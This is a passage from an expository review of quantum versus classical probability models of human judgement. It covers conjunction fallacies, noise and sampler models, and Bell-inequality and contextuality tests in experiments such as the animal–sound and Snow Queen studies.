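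Costello and colleagues tested the two accounts by asking 83 students in Dublin to estimate the chances of weather events such as cloud, frost and sleet, alone and in pairs. People in Ireland know these combinations well and use the same knowledge to judge both parts, so under the quantum account the events should be compatible and the fallacy rare. But the fallacy occurred in 37% to 66% of judgements, depending on the pair. The researchers also tested indirectly for incompatibility, by checking whether people who thought one event likelier gave different estimates for the pair from people who thought the other likelier. Only sunny and sleety showed a significant difference, a sign of incompatibility, and that pair had the lowest fallacy rate.

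The weather data also create a problem for the noise model. On average, students gave sleet a 24% chance and "cloudy and sleety" a 37% chance. Days with both cannot be more common than days with sleet, so the model can produce this gap only if people misread combinations more often than single events, and the gap cannot exceed the difference between the two misreading rates. The rate for combinations would therefore have to be at least 13 percentage points higher, which is more than a slight increase.

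Another experiment used events in a causal order, such as a rise in cigarette tax followed by a fall in smoking. In the quantum account, people consider the cause first, so they should never judge the combination more likely than the cause. But the 19 students committed the fallacy about equally often for causes (34% of judgements) and for effects (30%). The sample was small, and random errors would cause some fallacies under either account, but the quantum account does not explain why the rates were so similar.

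Some of Yearsley and Trueblood's results are hard to explain by noise. People rated some combinations above 50% on average and still rated them higher than one of the parts. Noise lowers estimates that are above 50%, and it lowers combinations more than their parts because combinations have additional noise. Costello and Watts respond that an earlier question can lower the estimate for a part through priming, but they acknowledge that this explanation needs more work.

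### The addition law and Bayes' rule

Costello and Watts base a more general objection on the addition law, the rule in which the noise model's errors cancel out:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In their own experiments, three sets of estimates gave averages of 0.00, 0.03 and −0.07. Christopher Fisher and Christopher Wolfe found an average of −0.03 for 34 descriptions of people, which resemble the Linda problem more closely than weather does. Costello and Watts argue that quantum probability can't explain these results. If people judge "and" and "or" in the same order, the left-hand side equals the interference term. In the Linda example it is

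0.976 + 0.024 − 0.093 − 0.998 = −0.091

This argument depends on the order being the same. To judge whether Linda is a feminist or a bank teller, a person can work out the chance that she is neither. "Not a bank teller" is much likelier than "not a feminist", so the rule of starting with the likelier description now puts the bank first. The chance of "neither" is then 0.976 × 0.095 = 0.093, the chance of "or" is 0.907, and the total becomes

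0.976 + 0.024 − 0.093 − 0.907 = 0

The cancellation is exact because the probabilities of the two descriptions add up to 1. In a two-dimensional model, it is still nearly exact when the sum is close to 1, as it often is when one description is likely and the other unlikely. The addition law is therefore weaker evidence against the quantum account than Costello and Watts suggest.

Bayes' rule gives a cleaner test, because a conditional probability fixes the order. Ordinary probability requires

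P(A) × P(B | A) − P(B) × P(A | B) = 0

In the quantum model, the first product is the probability of A and then B, and the second is the probability of B and then A. For Linda they are 0.093 and 0.002. In the same four sets of data, the average differences between the two products were between −0.03 and 0.00. Positive and negative differences could cancel in these averages, since the choice of which event to call A is arbitrary. But Costello and Watts also give averages for 16 separate pairs of events, and most are within 0.08 of zero, with one at −0.12. These pairs concern weather, politics and the economy, so a quantum modeller could call them compatible.

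Compatibility cannot explain the estimates for the cigarette tax and the other causal pairs. A tax rise and a fall in smoking can combine in four ways, and the four probabilities must add up to 100%, both in ordinary probability and in the quantum model if people always consider the cause first. The students' average totals for the five pairs ranged from 160% to 188%. Noise explains why the totals were too high, because it pushes four fairly small probabilities upwards. A quantum model needs a similar distortion between what a person believes and the number they report.

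### The quantum sequential sampler

Costello and Watts anticipated this remedy and objected that adding a distortion to the quantum model might spoil its earlier successes, that nothing in quantum theory justifies one, and that noise alone already explains the estimates. *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2025) develops such a model, the quantum sequential sampler. Quantum rules produce an internal probability, and a random process that unfolds over time turns it into a response. The quantum rules account for fallacies about combinations of events, and the random process accounts for the distortion and spread of the reported numbers.

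Its main rival is the Bayesian sampler, which Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater published in 2020. Like the noise model, it assumes that people draw a small sample of cases from memory or imagination. They count the cases correctly, but they know that a small sample is unreliable and adjust for it. Someone who finds *S* cases of an event in a sample of *N* reports

(*S* + β) / (*N* + 2β)

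where β measures how strongly they expected a middling probability beforehand. With β = 1, one case in ten becomes 2/12, or 17%. The adjustment pulls averages towards 50%, just as misreading does, and the pull is stronger in smaller samples. If people draw fewer cases for combinations, their average estimate for "feminist bank teller" can exceed their average for "bank teller". The two classical models differ in how much the estimates vary. An event that never appears in any sample always gets the same estimate from the Bayesian sampler if *N* and β stay the same, while misreading makes the estimates scatter.

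Huang and colleagues compared the models on a very large set of probability judgements. The judgements concerned the American presidential election, according to Pothos in *The Quantum Sequential Sampler*. *Quantum Sequential Sampler*, an earlier conference paper, reports that the model performed better than existing models on the largest data set of its kind. In their 2023 talk *Bridging subjective probability and probability responses*, Huang, Busemeyer and Pothos also reported that people systematically overestimated probabilities, which fits the inflated totals in the Dublin experiment.

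Huang and Busemeyer later compared the quantum sequential sampler with the noise model and the Bayesian sampler on the largest data set to date. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, committed fewer fallacies and broke fewer rules of probability. The quantum sampler captured this trend best. It also did better on the "normality identities", a further set of rules that estimates should satisfy. The two classical models had difficulty matching the average values for these rules and how those values varied with test scores, and they could not capture the pattern at all for two of the rules. Huang and Busemeyer also identified limitations of the quantum sampler.

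This is better evidence for the quantum account than the Linda problem alone, because the model has to reproduce many related estimates at once. But the model's advantage may come from its response process, which a classical model could also use. Researchers could test this by attaching the same response process to ordinary probabilities and seeing how much of the advantage remains. Both classical rivals also assume that making one estimate leaves memory unchanged. A fuller comparison would include a classical sampler with priming, in which thinking of Linda as a feminist changes the cases that come to mind next.

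## Tests that could rule out every classical model

A Markov model can reproduce any answers that people give one after another, so a stricter test needs two judgements that people make side by side without either influencing the other. The physicist John Bell devised such a test for pairs of particles in 1964. Several groups have since applied it to human judgements, but in their experiments the judgements have always influenced each other.

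### A bound for separate judgements

As a possible experiment, Tull and Ozawa suggest showing people a video and asking each of them one question about the sound and one about the picture. The question about the sound is either whether it is loud or whether it is far away. The question about the picture is either whether it is red or whether it is natural. This gives four groups of viewers. A viewer scores +1 if their two answers match (both yes or both no) and −1 if they differ. With invented numbers, the results might be:

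| | Is the picture red? | Is the picture natural? |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the sound loud?** | 85% match, average +0.7 | 85% match, average +0.7 |
| **Is the sound far away?** | 85% match, average +0.7 | 15% match, average −0.7 |

Adding the first three averages and subtracting the fourth gives 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 − (−0.7) = 2.8. Under the Bell inequality that Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published in 1969, this total must lie between −2 and 2.

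To see why, suppose that every viewer has a definite answer to all four questions, including the two that nobody asks them. Let *a* and *a*′ be the answers about the sound and *b* and *b*′ the answers about the picture, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The product of two answers is then +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so one viewer's total is

*ab* + *ab*′ + *a*′*b* − *a*′*b*′ = *a*(*b* + *b*′) + *a*′(*b* − *b*′)

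If *b* and *b*′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first is zero and the second is +2 or −2. Every viewer's total is therefore +2 or −2, and the average over any population lies between these values. A joint distribution of the four answers describes a mix of such viewers, so the same bound applies. It also holds if answers are partly random, as long as the chance of each answer depends only on the viewer's state and the question being answered.

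A quantum model can exceed 2 if it uses an entangled state, in which the part for the sound and the part for the picture cannot be described separately. The most it can reach is 2√2 (about 2.83), the Tsirelson bound. The largest conceivable total is 4, which occurs when the answers always match in three groups and never in the fourth.

The proof uses the same *a* in *ab* and in *ab*′, so it fails if a viewer's answer about loudness depends on whether they are also judging redness or naturalness. Physicists can place two particles so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time, but two questions put to one person can't be separated in this way. Researchers can check part of this condition by testing whether the same share of people say "loud" whichever question about the picture they are also asked. Tull and Ozawa call this requirement no-signalling, and regard it as perhaps the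 main barrier to using Bell's argument in psychology.

### Animals and the sounds they make

Aerts and Sozzo (2011), in *Quantum structure in cognition*, asked 81 people to pick good examples of the phrase "The Animal Acts". Each person made four choices, each time from four combinations of an animal and a sound. The percentages in each block of four add up to 100, apart from rounding:

| | Growls | Whinnies | Snorts | Meows |
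|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 5% | 63% | 59% | 2% |
| Bear | 26% | 6% | 30% | 9% |
| Tiger | 78% | 9% | 15% | 9% |
| Cat | 9% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

If Horse, Tiger, Growls and Snorts count as +1 and the alternatives as −1, the top left block has an average of −0.78 and the others have averages of 0.36, 0.65 and 0.63. Subtracting the first from the sum of the others gives 2.42. Aerts and Sozzo concluded that the concepts "Animal" and "Acts" are entangled, meaning only that the correlations between them are non-classical. *Entanglement in Cognition violating Bell Inequalities Beyond Cirel'son's Bound* (2021) reports a total of 2.79 from a new test of the same phrase.

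Aerts and Sozzo had expected a violation because people know that horses whinny, bears and tigers growl, and cats meow. The same knowledge provides an ordinary explanation. Dzhafarov and Kujala (2012), in *On selective influences, marginal selectivity, and Bell/CHSH inequalities*, pointed out that people's choice of animal depended on the sounds on offer. They chose Cat over Tiger 14% of the time when the sounds were growling and whinnying, and 77% when the sounds were snorting and meowing. The bound of 2 does not apply when one choice depends on the options for the other, so exceeding it does not rule out classical models.

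Aerts, Gabora and Sozzo argue in *Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012) that disturbance would push the total back to between −2 and 2, so a larger total would be more convincing. But some disturbances push the total outside that range. Someone who always picks "The Horse Whinnies", "The Horse Snorts", "The Tiger Growls" and "The Cat Meows" has a total of 4, although their choices are neither random nor quantum.

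Aerts and his colleagues accept the shifts. *Quantum and Concept Combination, Entangled Measurements and Prototype Theory* (2013) reports that people preferred Horse to Bear 53% of the time when no sounds were offered, and 68% or 62% of the time when they were, depending on the pair of sounds. *Quantum Structure in Cognition, Origins, Developments, Successes and Expectations* (2015) interprets such shifts as a sign that the measurements are entangled as well as the state. On this view, choosing an animal and a sound is a single act that cannot be split into two separate choices. Tull and Ozawa reply that Bell's theorem then cannot rule out a classical model, because such a model can also treat the choice as one act and give each combination its observed probability.

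### Allowing for direct influence

Dzhafarov and Kujala later developed Contextuality-by-Default, a theory that allows for these shifts. If 14% of people choose Cat with one pair of sounds and 77% with the other, at least 63% must choose differently in the two cases. Researchers using the theory allow each question only this minimum change, then check whether a single joint distribution could produce all the observed pairs of answers. If none can, the data are contextual, meaning that the answers to some question must differ between pairings by more than the shifts in the percentages require.

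For two pairs of questions, the corrected bound is

*S* ≤ 2 + Δ

Here *S* is the Bell total, ignoring its sign, with the minus sign placed wherever it makes the total largest. Δ is twice the sum of the shifts in the four questions' percentages. In the animal experiment, the shifts were 6 points for Horse, 63 for Tiger, 56 for Growls and 64 for Snorts, so Δ is 3.78 and the corrected bound is 5.78. The observed *S* of 2.42 is far below that bound. *S* cannot be more than 4, so no data with shifts this large could have exceeded the bound. Contextuality is possible only if the shifts add up to less than 100 points.

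An experiment on wind directions, whose results Tull and Ozawa reproduce, was a fairer test because its data could have been contextual. Participants picked pairs of compass directions as examples of "Two Different Wind Directions". The shifts added up to only 34 points, which makes the corrected bound 2.68. The Bell total was 2.48, below that bound, so the data were not contextual.

Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, applied the correction to a range of earlier data. They found no contextuality in how people understood 23 ambiguous phrases, such as "apple chip", after seeing words that suggested one meaning or another. The results for these phrases fell short of the corrected bound by 0.42 to 2.88. They also found no contextuality in their own laboratory's experiments, in which a few participants each made 1,000 to 2,000 adjustments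 to match one shape or dot to another. *Testing Contextuality in Cyclic Psychophysical Systems of High Ranks* (2016) extended this negative result to larger arrangements of six and eight linked measurements.

They also examined 73 pairs of poll questions asked in both orders. Under the corrected bound, reversing the order cannot change the share of matching answers by more than the total change in the two "yes" shares. Even the baseball poll, which violates the QQ equality, stays within this bound: its share of matching answers changed by 15 points, and the limit was 24. Six of the 73 pairs exceeded the bound slightly, about as expected from chance.

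This result does not count against the projection model, which predicts it, because any poll that satisfies the QQ equality is noncontextual.

### The Snow Queen and Alice's dinner

After these negative results, Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, designed an experiment to make *S* as large as possible. They told 1,799 people on Mechanical Turk about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story *The Snow Queen*. Each person then chose one of two characters and one of two descriptions, and the choices had to fit the story. Among the people who followed this instruction, the results were:

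| Characters offered | Descriptions offered | Most common answer | Other correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerda, Troll | beautiful, unattractive | Gerda, beautiful (89%) | Troll, unattractive (11%) |
| Gerda, Troll | kind, evil | Gerda, kind (84%) | Troll, evil (16%) |
| Snow Queen, old Finn woman | beautiful, unattractive | Snow Queen, beautiful (84%) | Finn woman, unattractive (16%) |
| Snow Queen, old Finn woman | kind, evil | Snow Queen, evil (63%) | Finn woman, kind (37%) |

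If Gerda, the Snow Queen, "beautiful" and "kind" count as +1, correct answers always match in the first three rows and never in the last, so *S* is 4. The largest shift was for "kind", which 84% chose when the characters offered were Gerda and the Troll, and 37% when they were the Snow Queen and the Finn woman. The shifts add up to 77 points, which gives a corrected bound of 3.55. The data exceed it by 0.45, with a 99.99% interval from 0.23 to 0.67. Including the 8% or so of people who gave incorrect answers reduces the excess to 0.28, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.51.

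Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues (2018), in *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making*, ran six similar experiments with 6,192 people. In one, a woman called Alice orders two of three courses and wants one to be high in calories and the other low. The software rejected any other combination. Nobody could have fixed choices for all three courses that satisfy Alice every time, because with only two calorie levels, at least two of the three courses must match. The other experiments had similar rules, and in all six the data are contextual if the shifts add up to less than 100 points:

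| Alice's choices | Sum of the shifts | Excess over the corrected bound |
|---|---|---|
| Presents, one expensive and one cheap | 23 points | 1.55 |
| Clothes, one plain and one fancy | 28 points | 1.44 |
| Courses, one high and one low in calories | 32 points | 1.36 |
| Exercises, one hard and one easy | 39 points | 1.22 |
| Paths in similar directions | 62 points | 0.76 |
| Figures of similar colour | 149 points | −0.98 |

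The rules alone do not guarantee contextuality, as the coloured figures confirm. In reply to the objection that the rules force the result, Cervantes and Dzhafarov say that correct answers can also be noncontextual, and that changing each percentage in the Snow Queen experiment by 7 points could have made its results noncontextual. If the percentages were random, about two thirds of such experiments would be noncontextual.

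This reply is correct, but the rules still determine the entire Bell total. The participants determine only how much the percentages shift, so "contextual" here means that people followed the rules and that their preferences did not depend too strongly on the pairing. Three coins, which are entirely classical, could exceed the corrected bound by more than any of Basieva's participants did. One coin would have "high-calorie starter, low-calorie main course" on one side and the reverse on the other, and the other two would do the same for the remaining pairs of courses. The percentages would not shift at all, so the coins would exceed the bound by 2, the maximum.

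Yearsley and Halliwell (2019), in *Contextuality in Human Decision Making in the Presence of Direct Influences*, build a classical model of this kind, in which a participant picks the first course at random, with whatever probability fits the data, and then picks the opposite for the second. This model reproduces the published results, although the choice of one course completely determines the other. Yearsley and Halliwell attribute the disagreement to the meaning of "direct influence". Contextuality-by-Default counts an influence only if it changes how often people choose each option. But two coins that always land the same way when tossed together influence each other, even if each still comes up heads half the time.

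Cervantes and Dzhafarov regard influences that do not show up in the percentages as artificial constructions, and compare them to a conspiracy by nature. This view is reasonable for distant particles but less convincing for Alice's dinner, where participants are instructed to make one choice depend on the other.

Basieva and colleagues do not claim to have excluded classical models. They say that Contextuality-by-Default lies within ordinary probability theory and that ordinary psychological models can produce contextual data. In one example, each participant starts with a preference for each of the three courses and picks an allowed pair at random if those preferences break the rule. This model fits their three-choice experiments exactly, though it uses seven adjustable parameters to fit three percentages.

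### The temporal Bell inequality

A temporal Bell inequality applies similar reasoning to answers at different times. Suppose people could answer yes or no at three moments, but researchers ask each person at only two. Anyone whose first and third answers would differ must have changed their answer between the first and second moments or between the second and third. The share of people whose first and third answers differ therefore cannot exceed the share whose first and second differ plus the share whose second and third differ, provided that asking does not change later answers.

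Asano, Khrennikov and colleagues tested an inequality of this kind with an ambiguous drawing of a staircase. About 150 people saw the drawing at 11 tilts and said each time which of two surfaces was in front. One group saw the tilts in rising order, another in falling order and the third in random order. The researchers reported a violation. But when Dzhafarov and colleagues took the data from three of the tilts and corrected for shifts between the groups, the result was 1.23 below the bound. Even a clear violation would rule out only Bayesian models, because earlier answers or pictures may affect later ones.

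### What a convincing test would need

Tull and Ozawa recommend that researchers look for Bell violations in human judgements, but they do not report any that meet their conditions. The two judgements should concern separate aspects of a task, such as the sound and picture of a video, and the percentages for each question should not depend on which question it is paired with. Ideally, the order of the questions should not affect the answers either. A total above 2 would then be evidence against classical models that keep the judgements separate. If the total were no higher than 2.83, a quantum model could account for it.

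Such a result would still not exclude every classical model. Tull and Ozawa prove that whenever the percentages satisfy no-signalling, the data can be reproduced by a Markov model in which the answer to the first question affects the answer to the second, with the same results whichever question comes first. To argue against classical models, researchers would have to show that this hidden influence is implausible. In physics the distance between the particles makes it implausible, but Yearsley and Halliwell suspect that psychology has no equivalent.
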